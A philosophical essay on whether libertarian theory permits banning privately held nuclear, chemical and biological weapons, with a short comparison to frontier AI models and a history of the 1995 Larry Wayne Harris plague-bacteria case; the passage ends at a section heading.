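# Whether a minimal state may ban private weapons of mass destruction, and whether frontier AI is like them

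## The minimal state and the problem of weapons not yet used

Libertarianism is a family of political views that give each person strong rights over their own body and property and allow force for little besides protecting those rights. Some libertarians accept a minimal state, also called a night-watchman state, which only enforces contracts and protects people against force, theft and fraud. Others, the anarcho-capitalists, reject even that much government and want competing private firms to supply police and courts. Both groups face a problem when someone privately owns a weapon of mass destruction (a nuclear, biological or chemical weapon able to kill large numbers of people indiscriminately) but has never used it or threatened anyone. Nearly everyone wants somebody to be able to take the weapon away, but libertarian theory offers no obvious justification for doing so, since the owner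 has not yet hurt anyone. A similar dispute has arisen over the most capable AI systems, which some people compare to such weapons and others to ordinary tools.

### What a minimal state may do

The standard defence of the minimal state is *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), by the American philosopher Robert Nozick. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Robert Nozick*, his state has a police force, an army, and courts that settle disputes over contracts and property. It does not pay for health care, schools or poor relief, and it does not protect adults from themselves. Nozick would have opposed a law making motorcyclists wear helmets, because the rider chooses the danger and bears it. That argument does not apply to owning a bomb, because the people who live nearby have not chosen the danger.

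The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Robert Nozick's Political Philosophy* describes rights in Nozick's theory as side constraints, which limit what anyone may do to a person even for a very good end. If a bystander could stop a killer from murdering three people only by killing a fourth, innocent person, the bystander must not do it, even though fewer people would die. A libertarian of Nozick's kind therefore cannot defend a weapons ban just by counting the lives it will probably save, as an ordinary politician can, because taking a peaceful owner's property by force may itself violate a right.

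The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Libertarianism* notes that Nozick did not want to rule out that rights might be overridden to prevent "catastrophic moral horror". The destruction of a city would surely qualify. But he gave no account of how likely the horror must be or who decides, and a libertarian who relies on the exception concedes that the theory of rights gives no answer where people most need one. A reason inside the theory is therefore worth looking for first.

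### Non-aggression, and the case against any state

Most libertarians start from the non-aggression principle, which forbids using or threatening force against another's person or property except in defence. The economist Murray Rothbard, its best-known champion, called it an axiom. In the chapter of *For a New Liberty* that appears online as the Mises Institute's *Property and Exchange*, he defined aggression as starting the use or threat of physical violence. By this definition, a robber who demands money at knifepoint has aggressed before he touches anyone, and his victim may use force without waiting to be hurt. Libertarians commonly also grant people a right to restrain someone who is about to violate their rights, but a man asleep upstairs from his bomb is not about to do so.

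Anarcho-capitalists think this principle leaves no room for a state. *The Background, Failure, and Aftermath of Nozick's Attempt to Justify the State* (Warren 2026) credits the name "anarcho-capitalism" to Rothbard, though it first appeared in print in a 1969 piece by Karl Hess. In the society Rothbard envisioned, people buy protection much as they buy insurance. Firms compete on price and quality, and because clients do not want to pay for gun battles, the firms agree beforehand on arbitrators to settle disputes between their customers. A firm that protects criminals counts as an outlaw, and the others may suppress it by force.

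In an essay for the fiftieth anniversary of Nozick's book, the philosopher Eric Mack sets out Rothbard's two charges against even the smallest state. The first is that the state taxes, and taking people's money without their consent is theft, whatever the money pays for. The second is that the state holds a monopoly. To be a state, it must stop honest rival firms from protecting their own clients, even though those firms have attacked nobody. Roy Childs, then twenty, put the monopoly charge to the novelist Ayn Rand, who supported a minimal state, in an open letter of 1969, and she responded by cancelling his subscription to her newsletter. As Warren retells the argument, suppose a citizen sets up a service that competes with the government's. If the government closes the service down, it has used force first. If it leaves the service alone, it has given up its monopoly and become one firm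 among several.

The charge about taxes may not apply to Nozick. Mack reads Nozick's state as selling its services to customers and taxing nobody, whereas the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy says it taxes citizens to pay for the police and the army. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy agrees with Mack and attributes the confusion to some poorly chosen wording by Nozick. The monopoly charge does apply, and Nozick spent a large part of the book answering it. He argued that protection firms would tend to merge or federate, since a client gains when most of the people he might quarrel with use the same courts. The dominant firm could then forbid its rivals to use methods of trial and punishment that were too risky for its clients, provided it compensated the rivals or their customers.

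Rothbard rejected the appeal to risk outright. In a chapter of *The Ethics of Liberty*, available as Mises Daily's *Robert Nozick and the Immaculate Conception of the State*, he argued that no one may coerce a person who has not committed an overt act of aggression. If fear of what others might do could justify coercion, he saw no limit to it. For example, he argued, the state could ban alcohol because drinkers commit more crimes than sober people, then compensate the drinkers with free grape juice. Warren, writing nearly half a century after Rothbard first replied to Nozick, takes Rothbard's side. Mack sent Warren almost nine thousand words of comments, and Warren attributes their length partly to how much Mack disagreed.

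The dispute over whether there should be a state is therefore also, in large part, a dispute about nuclear weapons. If Rothbard is right that risk never justifies force, he cannot forbid these weapons because they are risky and must find another objection to them. Nozick can appeal to risk, but he must explain how much risk is too much and why his answer would not also justify banning whisky.

### From the pistol to the bomb

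Libertarians developed their view of weapons by thinking about guns. Block and Block (2000) argue in *Toward a Universal Libertarian Theory of Gun (Weapon) Control* that owning a pistol is neither an invasion nor a threat. They distinguish brandishing a gun from keeping it locked in a drawer or carrying it peaceably in a holster. They don't accept potential danger as sufficient grounds for a ban, because the same reasoning would ban cars, scissors, letter openers and even the legs of karate fighters. Rothbard had already argued in *For a New Liberty* that "no physical object is in itself aggressive", since a gun, a knife or a stick can be used for attack, for defence, or for purposes unrelated to crime. He thought the law should pursue criminals and leave peaceful owners alone.

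This argument does not depend on the size of the weapon. Block and Block themselves raise the difficulty that if owning a pistol violates no rights, neither does owning a rifle. The same reasoning extends to the machine gun, the bazooka, the tank, the jet fighter and finally the nuclear bomb, which also does no harm until somebody sets it off. A possession ban punishes or prevents holding a thing, whether or not anyone has used it. A libertarian who wants such a ban for the bomb but not for the pistol needs a reason that starts to apply somewhere along that series.

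Rothbard's practical objections to gun control have almost no force against a ban on nuclear bombs. He argued that criminals would ignore a gun ban while honest people lost their means of defence. Drawing on the law professor Don Kates, he added that America had over fifty million handgun owners and that at least two-thirds of them would disobey, so the police would enforce the law mainly against people they disliked. But people do not use nuclear bombs to defend themselves against robbers, and there are not millions of owners among whom the police could choose. Rothbard's objection in principle still applies, because a bomb, like a gun, is a physical object.

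Ten years before *For a New Liberty*, Rothbard himself concluded that the very existence of nuclear weapons deserves condemnation. He did so in a 1963 essay, excerpted in Mises Daily as *A Libertarian Theory of War*. He can hold both positions only if something sets nuclear weapons apart from guns, knives and sticks, and there are four candidates for that difference.

- The weapon has no rightful use. By this aiming test, which Rothbard and the Blocks apply, a person may own a weapon only if its force can stay confined to aggressors, and the force of a nuclear bomb in a city cannot.
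- Possession is itself a threat. A man who points a gun at his neighbour already commits aggression, and an armed bomb in a cellar arguably points at the whole neighbourhood all the time.
- Possession imposes too great a risk. The bomb may go off by accident, or a thief may take it, and the people nearby never agreed to bear that chance, any more than Mack's householder agreed to a one-in-ten chance that the dead tree next door will fall on his house.
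- Waiting for the crime leaves no one able to respond. Libertarian law normally lets people act and makes the wrongdoer answer for it afterwards, which presupposes that some victims and courts survive and that the wrongdoer can pay.

These reasons would not ban the same things. If the reason is that the weapon has no rightful use, even the most trustworthy owner must give it up, however well guarded it is. If the reason is risk, good locks and guards might reduce the danger to a level the neighbours have to tolerate. The argument from risk may also rule out too much, since a nuclear power station or a laboratory that studies deadly viruses could kill bystanders as well. Block and Block want both to stay legal because neither is a weapon, but the purpose of a facility does not reduce its danger. The argument from threats is hard to apply to a bomb that nobody knows about. The argument that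 no one could respond covers only very large harms, so it would allow pistols, as a libertarian would wish, but perhaps also a single canister of poison gas.

### Nuclear, chemical and biological weapons

All three kinds of weapon can kill many people at once, and their users can seldom choose who dies. The weapons differ in what a person needs to make one, and so in what a ban has to control.

A nuclear bomb needs highly enriched uranium or plutonium, which are scarce and require large, expensive facilities to produce. A government can therefore monitor bomb-making largely by monitoring these materials. Block and Block understate how hard the materials are to get when they describe the knowledge for building a bomb as widely dispersed and the raw materials as affordable.

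Chemical weapons are made from ordinary industrial chemicals. Chlorine, which armies used as a poison gas in the First World War, also disinfects drinking water. No government could sensibly ban it, and owning some reveals very little about a firm's intentions.

Most biological weapons use living organisms, so someone who obtains a small sample can grow a large stock from it. Guarding most of the world's supply therefore achieves less than it does with uranium. A contagious disease also keeps spreading after the attack, including to places uninvolved in the conflict. But hospitals and vaccine makers could not do their work under a law that banned everyone from holding dangerous organisms.

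### Frontier AI

Developers create an AI model of the kind in dispute by training a computer program on enormous amounts of text and other data, rather than by writing its behaviour line by line. During training, they adjust billions of numbers, called parameters or weights, until the program's output comes close to what they want. Training a leading model takes a great deal of money and many thousands of specialised chips. The finished weights are a file that anyone who obtains it can copy, and running the model takes far less hardware than training it. "Frontier AI" means the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, so an unchanged model can stop being frontier AI within months.

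Developers add safeguards by training the model to refuse some requests, such as for help making a nerve agent, and often by running separate programs that screen what users ask and what the model returns. How much these measures achieve depends partly on how the model is released. With a closed model, the developer keeps the weights on computers it controls and users send requests over the internet, so the developer can look for misuse, shut an account or withdraw the model. With an open-weight model, the developer publishes the weights. Anyone with the hardware can then run the model and alter it, including by training away the refusals, and the developer cannot recall the copies.

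Many models now also operate as agents, which work through a task step by step instead of stopping after one answer as a chatbot does. Software connects the model to tools such as a web browser, a command line or an email account, and keeps feeding the result of each step back into the model until the task is finished or someone interrupts it. An agent can run for hours without a person checking it, so someone can set it to work without choosing, or even foreseeing, each action it takes.

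Some people who argue about the law of frontier AI regard a sufficiently capable model as a weapon, or close to one. It may help a person with little training break into computer networks or culture a pathogen, the damage would spread beyond any aggressor, and a copied file is harder to recover than a bomb. On this view, a government may forbid people to hold or publish the weights even if nobody has been harmed yet. Others regard the same model as a general-purpose tool, like the computer it runs on. A model that can find a flaw in a bank's software can find it for the bank, and many users only want help with letters, homework or code. On this view, the law should treat the model like a kitchen knife and punish people who do harm with it instead of banning it.

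## A nuclear bomb in a city basement

A man in a large city keeps a working nuclear bomb in his basement. He bought the parts honestly, he has threatened nobody, and he says he will never set it off. Critics of gun rights often use this example to embarrass libertarians. Most libertarians want his neighbours to be able to take the bomb away, but they disagree about whether their principles allow it.

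### Weapons that nobody can aim

Rothbard (1963), in *War, Peace, and the State*, began his argument about nuclear weapons with an ordinary theft. If Smith steals from Jones, Jones may fight him off and chase him. But Jones may not fire a machine gun into a crowd or bomb a building with innocent people inside to catch him. Doing so would make Jones a criminal too, perhaps a worse one than Smith. Rothbard allowed no exception for good motives. A man who harms an innocent person because he is starving or trying to save his relatives still commits a crime, though a court may later go easier on him.

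Rothbard argued that an archer or a rifleman can choose to hit only criminals, whereas a nuclear weapon, like an ordinary bomb dropped from an aircraft, kills whoever is nearby. The only exception he could imagine was a vast region inhabited entirely by criminals. He concluded that nobody can ever justify using a nuclear weapon or threatening to use one, and therefore condemned the existence of such weapons.

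Rothbard was thinking mainly of governments. He argued that if a man may not use a nuclear weapon to defend his own life, a state may not use one either, and he called nuclear disarmament the highest political good that people could pursue. A minimal state therefore cannot use his argument to disarm the man in the basement while keeping its own warheads.

However, a rule that Rothbard laid down in 1982 seems to protect the man. In an article on air pollution, which Block and Block quote at length, Rothbard wrote that people may do whatever they like unless they commit an overt act of aggression. If it is unclear whether someone is doing so, the courts must leave him alone until his accuser proves guilt beyond a reasonable doubt.

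The two positions are consistent, but only because the 1963 argument proves less than it first appears to. A person can condemn a thing without claiming a right to seize it. Rothbard remarks in a footnote that a libertarian temperance campaigner may think drinking unwise without denying anyone's right to drink. He wanted citizens to put pressure on their governments, and he did not discuss raids on private owners. To derive a ban from the two texts together, a libertarian has to show that owning the bomb is already an overt act of aggression. A government that promises to answer an attack by destroying cities openly threatens the people who live in them, so this is easier to show of such a government than of the man in the basement, who has made no such threat.

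### Population density and the power of weapons

Block and Block try to justify the ban by turning Rothbard's remark about aiming into the aiming test, which a weapon passes if its owner can aim it. Bazookas and battleships both pass. The weapon need not be very accurate. Guided missiles sometimes miss their targets, but the Blocks reply that pistols and baseball bats sometimes hit the wrong person too. A missile would fail only if it came down in random places.

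The Blocks then find an exception to their own ban. A nuclear weapon could destroy a meteor on its way to Earth, or hostile aliens on another planet, without harming anyone innocent. They take such cases seriously because they want libertarian law to hold in every possible universe. They reply that only someone with a suitable rocket could use the bomb in this way, and such rockets cost billions of dollars, so hardly anyone with a bomb in the basement could claim the exception. But a billionaire who owned such a rocket could claim it, and his bomb would be as dangerous to his neighbours as anyone else's.

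The Blocks conclude from these cases that, as a general rule, the more crowded a place is, the weaker the weapons people may own there. They illustrate this with a graph whose horizontal axis is population density, from outer space through Jupiter, desert, countryside and city to a world as crowded as a packed phone booth. The vertical axis is the power of weapons, from a fingernail to a hydrogen bomb. Weapons below a downward-sloping line are legal, and those above it are illegal.

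If 1,000 people lived evenly spaced across Jupiter, each could be allowed to keep an atom bomb in the basement, because the blast and fallout would reach nobody else. In the Sahara or Antarctica, fallout would still harm a few innocent people, but a person might be allowed to own a "clean" bomb or a large amount of TNT. In the phone-booth world, nobody could fire a pistol, or perhaps even use a knife, without hurting bystanders, so the law could ban both.

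The Blocks do not claim that anyone can really measure power and density on a common scale. If someone could, they say, the dividing line would be a rectangular hyperbola, which means that power multiplied by density would be the same at every point along it. This product has a simple meaning if power is the area that a weapon devastates:

area devastated × people per unit of area = number of people caught

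In a city with 5,000 people per square kilometre, a bomb that devastates 10 square kilometres hits about 50,000 people. On the Blocks' Jupiter, each inhabitant has about 61 million square kilometres, an area larger than Asia. The same bomb, set off at a random spot there, would have roughly a one in six million chance of hitting anyone.

The arithmetic explains why Jupiter seems so harmless, but density is only a rough substitute for the aiming test, which concerns the innocent people within range. An average does not show where those people are. A man on Jupiter who put his bomb against his only neighbour's wall would endanger that neighbour however empty the rest of the planet was. The hyperbola also needs a cut-off, an acceptable number of people caught, whereas Rothbard's rule against harming the innocent allows none.

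### The collector, the reactor and the distant trigger

The man in the basement might be a collector who only wants to look at his bomb. The Blocks offer him the empty casing. If he insists that only a live bomb gives him the artistic thrill he wants, they tell him "too bad", because if it exploded, nobody could confine the harm to him or to wrongdoers.

The same is true of a nuclear power station, and an airliner can crash on people who never agreed to the risk. The Blocks still allow both, as well as virus laboratories, because none of these is a weapon. They think a ban on everything that might hurt a bystander would also cover baseball stadiums without roofs, since a home run can break a window.

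The idea behind this distinction is sensible, since a power station has a normal use that harms nobody, whereas any explosion of the bomb in a city would kill innocent people. But the collector also has a harmless use for his bomb. The Blocks can rule against him only by judging objects by their designers' intentions, which are an odd reason to use force against an owner who does not share them.

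The Blocks recognise that Rothbard's 1982 rule puts the burden of proof on the neighbours. They reply that courts should ask what a reasonable person would conclude, and that if anyone's private perception counts, it should be the potential victim's. In their example, an actor rehearsing a part runs at a stranger with a rubber knife and shouts "Kill!" The stranger shoots him dead, which the Blocks call self-defence. They argue that the neighbours may likewise treat the bomb as a threat, whatever the collector says about art. They do not think this reasoning would ground the airlines, because no reasonable person regards an airliner as a weapon.

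This does not satisfy Rothbard's rule. Proof beyond reasonable doubt applies to questions of fact, and the facts are not in doubt, since the collector admits that he has a live bomb. The neighbours have to establish that keeping it counts as aggression, which is a question of law. The actor is also a poor comparison, because he charges at a stranger with what looks like a knife, while the collector just sits at home.

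The Blocks' last puzzle is whether the law should forbid a bomb whose trigger is a mile away, or 100 yards, or an inch, or a millimetre. If the parts are almost touching, a sneeze might set off the bomb, but a determined criminal can easily cover a mile. A law against owning parts that someone could assemble would end up forbidding people to store copper, zinc and uranium, which the Blocks call absurd. They admit that they have no real solution and leave the matter to the judgement of a reasonable person. They note that courts have the same trouble deciding how close a fist must come to a man's nose before he may hit back.

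The puzzle should not arise for the Blocks, because moving the trigger does not change the explosion, and so the distance is irrelevant under the aiming test. The distance matters to someone who worries about accidents and surprise attacks. It would also matter to Nozick, because the owner must still decide to fetch the trigger, and Nozick suggested that nobody may forbid an act that can cause harm only if someone later decides to do wrong. By treating the distance as important, the Blocks have begun to argue about risk.

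### Whether owning a bomb is aggression

Fegley and Dominiak reject the ban altogether in *Property Rights and Gun Control* (2021). Walter Block defends it in *Rejoinder to Fegley and Dominiak on Property Rights and Gun Control* (2023), where he maintains that possessing a nuclear weapon violates rights in itself. Fegley and Dominiak quote his arguments and answer them one at a time in *Reply to Block on Property Rights and Gun Control* (2025).

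Their most basic objection is that possession is not an act. Libertarian rights are negative, so a person can violate them only by acting, not by failing to act or by being in a certain condition. Fegley and Dominiak regard possession as a condition, a relation between a person, a thing and everyone he can keep away from it. They cite the legal philosopher Michael Moore, who observes that American laws against possession really punish people either for acquiring the thing or for failing to get rid of it.

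Block answered with the examples of a thief who keeps stolen goods and a kidnapper who holds a victim in his basement. The kidnapper finished capturing his victim long ago, yet he is plainly still a criminal. Block added that even keeping an apple is an economic act, because the owner could have sold it. Fegley and Dominiak replied that the law cannot use this economic sense of "act", because leaving a stranger to drown would also be an act in that sense, and libertarians do not want to make rescue compulsory. They also pointed out that if holding a victim were an act, the kidnapper would be acting in his sleep, and might even go on acting for two years after his death if he died just after locking the door.

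They are right about the apple, and the example of the dead kidnapper is hard to answer. But rescuers may break down the door because the victim is still locked up against her will, even if the kidnapper is asleep or dead and so no longer acting. The rescuers do need a victim whose rights someone has violated, such as the kidnapped woman or the owner of the stolen goods. The collector bought his uranium from a willing seller, and his neighbours still have everything they had before. Block's examples therefore fail even if possession is an act.

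A legislator might avoid the argument by banning the acquisition of bombs, since buying or building one is certainly an act. Fegley and Dominiak anticipate this and reply that a man can acquire a bomb in secret, and that a threat nobody hears is not a threat. They add that self-defence requires an imminent attack, and acquiring a bomb is not one. They compare this to the case of a wife who kills her husband while he sleeps, which they say is not self-defence even if he has beaten her and will very likely beat her again.

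Block thought that the wife would be justified if she had no other way to stop the beatings. He also said that a live bomb in a city basement is an imminent danger if anything is. Fegley and Dominiak accused him of assuming what he had to prove. They have a point, since "imminent" ordinarily means soon and a bomb can sit in a basement for fifty years.

Block's remark about the wife suggests a better argument. The law can reasonably require people to wait for an attack to begin because they can usually still defend themselves then. The wife may have no chance once a stronger man wakes up, and the neighbours have none once the bomb explodes. If people have to wait only when waiting leaves them some defence, the imminence requirement doesn't apply to the bomb but usually does apply to the pistol, whose intended victim may still run or shoot back. This doesn't fully make the case against the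 collector, who, unlike the husband, has no record of violence. The argument also depends on how large and sudden the harm would be, so it would apply equally to a weapon its owner could aim perfectly.

The rubber knife case raises a separate problem for Block. Fegley and Dominiak say the actor had attacked nobody, so he never lost his right not to be shot. Block protested that the actor was not on a stage and that the stranger reasonably took him for a maniac. Most legal systems would excuse such a mistake, but the Blocks accept strict liability, under which people must answer for harm they cause even if they took reasonable care. By the same rule, neighbours would have to answer for storming the collector's house if they found only an empty casing.

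Fegley and Dominiak's best-known character is Karen, who fears her neighbour's AR-15, a semi-automatic rifle, as much as other people fear a nuclear bomb. If the fear of potential victims decides what counts as a threat, Karen can have the rifle banned. Block replied that the two weapons are vastly different, because a rifle can be used against criminals alone, while a nuclear weapon kills everyone for miles around. Fegley and Dominiak answered that he still had not explained why his feelings count and Karen's do not. They added that the Blocks' own graph implies a ban on rifles in Karen's suburb.

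The example of Karen defeats Block's appeal to fear. Once he relies on what the weapons can do, his argument doesn't need the neighbours' feelings, and he would do better to drop them. But the example does not show that a rifle and a bomb are alike. Fegley and Dominiak say that if Karen must trust the rifle's owner to hit only aggressors, she may as well trust the bomb's owner, because not setting off a bomb takes much less skill. However, the rifle's owner can fire in self-defence without harming anyone but the aggressor, which the bomb's owner cannot do. Fegley and Dominiak are also wrong about the suburb, because the Blocks say that their theory changes the older libertarian view only in nearly empty or impossibly crowded places, and a suburb is neither.

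Fegley and Dominiak also accuse Block of inconsistency. He has long argued that blackmail should be legal because two legal acts cannot combine into an illegal one. Living on Earth is legal, and on his account so is owning a nuclear bomb somewhere like Jupiter, yet he forbids people to do both at once. Fegley and Dominiak do not believe the rule themselves, so the inconsistency damages Block's defence of blackmail more than it damages the ban.

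### Who settled there first

Fegley and Dominiak propose property rights and agreements in place of density. The owner of a packed nightclub decides whether customers may bring pistols, and customers who dislike the rule can go elsewhere. Communities could set rules about weapons in the same way, or residents could rely on private agreements backed by insurers, so Karen and the gun enthusiasts would not have to live near each other. Fegley and Dominiak say that without such an agreement, merely having a weapon violates nobody's property rights.

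Block objected that a nightclub's rules do not settle what it owes the people next door, who may be trying to sleep at four in the morning. He also asked what happens if one community puts its atom bomb a foot from the border of another.

Rothbard's 1982 article gave Fegley and Dominiak an answer to the problem of noise. Suppose someone builds an airport on empty land, and a developer later puts up houses nearby. The new residents cannot force the airport to be quieter, because its owner acquired the right to make that much noise before they came. The same should hold for a settler on a remote planet who displays a nuclear bomb on his mantelpiece. If others move within range, they cannot demand that he disarm. He could even found a city within the blast radius and legally keep the bomb, as long as the newcomers knew about it when they came.

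This is a strong objection to the Blocks' graph, since it means that two equally crowded cities could rightly have different laws. It does not help the man in the basement, whose neighbours were there first and agreed to nothing. It also creates a problem for Fegley and Dominiak. The airport needs a right to make noise because the noise enters other people's land. An unexploded bomb sends nothing onto anyone's land, so it is not clear what right the settler acquires by arriving first. If the danger itself counts as an imposition on others, keeping a bomb among people who were there first violates their rights, and mere possession is not innocent. If the danger does not count, it makes no difference who arrived first.

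Fegley and Dominiak do not choose between these. They write that even if Block is right about possession in crowded places, the first settler's rules are what matter. But children born in the settler's city will not have agreed to those rules, and neither will people who live downwind of it. The rules also don't solve the problem of the bomb a foot from the border, and in a world this crowded, most large bombs would be close enough to somebody's border to raise that problem.

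### Bobby's trophy and the argument from risk

The philosopher Christopher Freiman used a similar case to argue against his fellow libertarians. In Bleeding Heart Libertarians' *A Dissenting View on Guns*, he describes Bobby, a brilliant scientist who builds a working atomic bomb in his garage and hangs it over the fireplace as a trophy. Bobby believes in the non-aggression principle and has no plans to attack anyone. Freiman thinks Bobby obviously may not keep the bomb, because the risk to others is too great. He then shows that each of three common arguments against gun control would also let Bobby keep it.

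One argument against gun control is that it deprives people of a means of self-defence. But Bobby could also defend himself with his bomb, by putting a sign on his lawn warning that he will bomb intruders and running to a shelter before it goes off. For readers who find that far-fetched, Freiman suggests that Bobby could instead release a deadly airborne disease to which he is immune. Another argument is that gun control takes people's property. Bobby acquired his materials justly and built the bomb with his own labour, so it is his under the theory of property that libertarians take from John Locke. The last argument is that an armed population can resist a tyrant, and a nuclear bomb should deter a tyrant at least as well as a handgun does.

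Freiman concludes that arguments about rights cannot settle whether governments should control guns, and that people should instead compare the harms and benefits, for example by finding out whether easier access to guns raises or lowers the rate of violent crime.

Rothbard's 1963 essay contains answers to two of these arguments. A libertarian right of self-defence does not include a right to kill the neighbours along with the burglar, and Bobby's sign threatens the whole street. On tyranny, Rothbard observed that rebels and the government they are fighting cannot use nuclear weapons against each other, because both live in the same territory and would blow themselves up. The argument from property is harder to answer, because a libertarian cannot just deny that Bobby owns what he made, and owning a thing normally includes the right to keep it.

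Mises Wire's *How Property Rights — Properly Understood — Limit the Spread of WMDs* takes up that argument using Rothbard's view that all rights are property rights. On this view, nobody may falsely shout "Fire!" in a crowded theatre, because the shouter breaks his agreement with the theatre's owner. Similarly, most landlords would presumably forbid tenants to store nuclear weapons. A homeowner has no landlord, but he still may not burden his neighbours unless he was doing so before they arrived. Bobby must therefore either live so far away that an accident would harm nobody or buy permission from everyone within range. Few people could afford that, whereas a homeowner can safely store a pistol even near other houses.

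This would disarm Bobby without any reference to fear or population density. But it treats the chance of an accident as something Bobby does to his neighbours' property, which amounts to an argument from risk, and Rothbard refused to accept risk as a reason for force. The argument also needs a limit. A pistol in a drawer might go off and send a bullet through the wall, and a tank of heating oil might catch fire, yet nobody expects their owners to buy permission from the whole street. The pistol's owner needs no permission because the risk is small enough, and someone has to decide how small that is. Freiman would decide by weighing costs against benefits, and Rothbard's theory of property supplies no other method.

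### Peace through more bombs

The French libertarian economist Bertrand Lemennicier welcomed the spread of nuclear weapons to more states, in an article that Mises Wire's *Nuclear Weapons* nominates as the stupidest libertarian article ever written. By this critic's account, he saw the existing nuclear powers as a cartel. Cartels are unstable because each member gains by cheating, so he expected more states to get the bomb, especially as it became cheaper. He put the probability of use at less than 0.45 per cent and argued that deadlier weapons deter attackers better. In his mathematical model, the frequency of nuclear war approaches zero as the number of nuclear powers approaches infinity.

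The critic complains that Lemennicier ignores disarmament and overlooks Rothbard's point about aiming. He also argues that people can use a weapon without firing it. A robber uses his gun when he points it at a cashier, and a government uses its warheads whenever fear of them makes other people obey it. If that is right, a nuclear-armed government commits the kind of overt aggression that Rothbard's rule requires, even if it never launches a missile. The comparison also applies to Bobby once he puts up his sign, but not to a collector who keeps his bomb secret, because he makes nobody afraid. Since nobody fears the secret bomb, it deters nobody, so Lemennicier's argument gives no reason to let the collector keep it.

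Lemennicier's conclusion would be hard to extend to private owners in any case. Suppose each of *n* owners has the same independent chance *p* of setting off a bomb in a given year. The chance of at least one explosion that year is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. If *p* is one in a thousand, this chance is about 1 per cent with ten owners and about 63 per cent with a thousand. The danger disappears as owners multiply only if *p* falls faster than 1/*n*. Fear of retaliation might reduce the chance of deliberate attacks that quickly, at least when the victims can tell who attacked them, but it does not prevent accidents or stop a thief or an owner who wants to die.

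### Breaking the principle to save the Earth

A libertarian who finds no right to seize the bomb might seize it anyway. In *Is There an "Anomalous" Section of the Laffer Curve?*, Block (2010) looks for a way to permit such acts without abandoning the non-aggression principle. He imagines all-powerful Martians who will destroy the Earth if the United States attacks them. The government can afford to attack only if it cuts tax rates, which are already so high that a cut would raise revenue. Some libertarians block the cut and save everyone, but in Block's view they have also helped steal the money that taxpayers would otherwise have kept.

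Block would give the rescuers a ticker-tape parade and then the full legal penalty, which they would willingly accept. On his revised view, libertarianism is a theory of punishment. It covers what should happen to people who commit aggression, but leaves open whether someone should commit it in an emergency. He treats a scene in *Dr. Strangelove* the same way. A soldier may shoot open a Coke machine to get coins for a telephone call that could prevent nuclear war, but someone must pay for the machine.

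Block himself finds that his proposal fails if the Martians threaten to destroy the Earth should anyone punish the rescuers. He admits that he then cannot both save the world and keep his principle. In February 2010, the economist Bryan Caplan asked on Econlib why Block did not give up at that point. Caplan thinks every absolute moral theory has devastating counterexamples, unless it is as empty as "always do the right thing". He called Block's proposal a "weird epicycle", after the circles that astronomers once added to their models to keep the Earth at the centre. He would treat libertarianism as a presumption that good enough reasons can outweigh.

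In *Rejoinder to Borer on the NAP* (2010), Block replied that a presumption leads down a slippery slope. If someone may break the principle to save the whole human race, he may presumably break it to save everyone but one person, then everyone but two, until any good cause justifies breaking it. Block thought libertarians could stay true to the principle without defying common sense by making rescuers answer for what they do. He held that if a hero kills an innocent person to appease the Martians, people should thank him and then put him to death. *Risking Aggression*, by Kris Borer, argues that the non-aggression principle can resolve these cases without any new theory. Block objected that Borer would let humanity perish before he allowed anyone to break the principle.

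Caplan has the stronger argument. Block's theory is on the same slope, because it allows people to break the principle for any purpose as long as they accept the penalty. Block also says in a footnote that he would keep rent control and the ban on drugs if abolishing them meant the end of the Earth, because he wants to minimize violations of the principle. Nozick's side constraints forbid that reasoning.

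Block's proposal would let the neighbours break in and dismantle the bomb, even if Fegley and Dominiak are right that its owner has done nothing wrong. They would then pay him for it and accept their punishment. This makes some sense as a single desperate act, but it could not work as a law, because a government cannot order its police to seize nuclear weapons and then punish each officer who obeys. Block concedes that some people will rescue others only if they face no legal penalty, and most police officers are probably among them. Caplan's presumption avoids this problem, because a court that accepts it can declare the seizure lawful. The court would still have to decide how likely an explosion must be to outweigh the owner's rights, and Caplan gives no figure.

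## Plague bacteria ordered by a private citizen, and the laws that ban weapons by material or by purpose

In 1995 American police found plague bacteria in the car of Larry Wayne Harris, of Lancaster, Ohio, a member of the white supremacist group Aryan Nations. He had bought three vials of *Yersinia pestis*, the bacterium that causes bubonic plague, and had threatened nobody. No federal law stopped him from keeping them. Congress changed that over the next seven years, and had two models to work from. Since 1946 the United States had controlled the explosive ingredients of nuclear bombs as materials, whatever their owners' purpose. The treaties on biological and chemical weapons use a purpose test, which counts a germ or chemical as a weapon unless its owner holds it for peaceful purposes, in types and quantities that fit those purposes.

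### Three vials in a glove compartment

Harris ordered the vials from the American Type Culture Collection, a private organisation in Maryland that supplies microorganisms to universities, laboratories and drug companies. He used the letterhead of a laboratory that did not exist. Burnham (1999), the FBI's head of domestic terrorism, told Congress in *Threat of Bioterrorism in America* that the supplier became suspicious when Harris called to ask about his order. The supplier consulted the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the federal public health agency, and the police soon found the vials in the glove compartment of Harris's Subaru. The Spokesman-Review's *Supremacist Pleads Guilty In Plague Case* reports that they also found carbines, blasting caps and white separatist literature in his house. Harris said that he was harmless and was researching a book on how families could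 protect themselves against germ warfare. Tests showed that the bacteria had lost much of their potency.

Prosecutors had trouble finding a crime to charge Harris with. According to Burnham, he "had broken no law in possessing the agent". The Los Angeles Times' *Man Arrested in Probe of Illegal Shipment of Plague Bacteria* reported that he first pleaded not guilty to receiving stolen property, a charge that carried at most 18 months in jail. Federal prosecutors later charged him with mail and wire fraud. The Cincinnati Enquirer reported that in April 1997 he admitted one count of wire fraud and prosecutors dropped three other counts. The judge gave him 18 months' probation and 200 hours of community service, and ordered him to stay away from germs outside approved laboratories and to stop claiming that he worked for the CIA.

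Even a minimal state could have brought these charges, since fraud is one of the few things it punishes. It could also have taken the vials, because Rothbard treated fraud as a kind of theft. On his view, a buyer who lies to get goods does not properly own them, and the police may return them to the seller. The neighbours of the collector with the nuclear bomb could not make this argument, because he bought his uranium honestly. But if Harris had told the truth and the supplier had still sold him the plague, he would have been just as dangerous, and prosecutors would have had nothing to charge him with.

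In February 1998 the FBI arrested Harris again, in Las Vegas, for carrying what agents thought was deadly anthrax. It was a harmless vaccine, according to the Los Angeles Times. The newspaper's *Community Infected by Germ-Warfare Fears* (1998) also reports that people in Lancaster had wondered for three years whether their neighbour wanted to prevent germ warfare or start it. A week after filing charges against Harris and a second man, William Leavitt, the Justice Department (1998) moved to dismiss them, though it still pursued Harris for breaking his probation. Under the strict liability that the Blocks accept, the government would owe compensation for its mistake to at least Leavitt.

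### From banning transfers to banning possession

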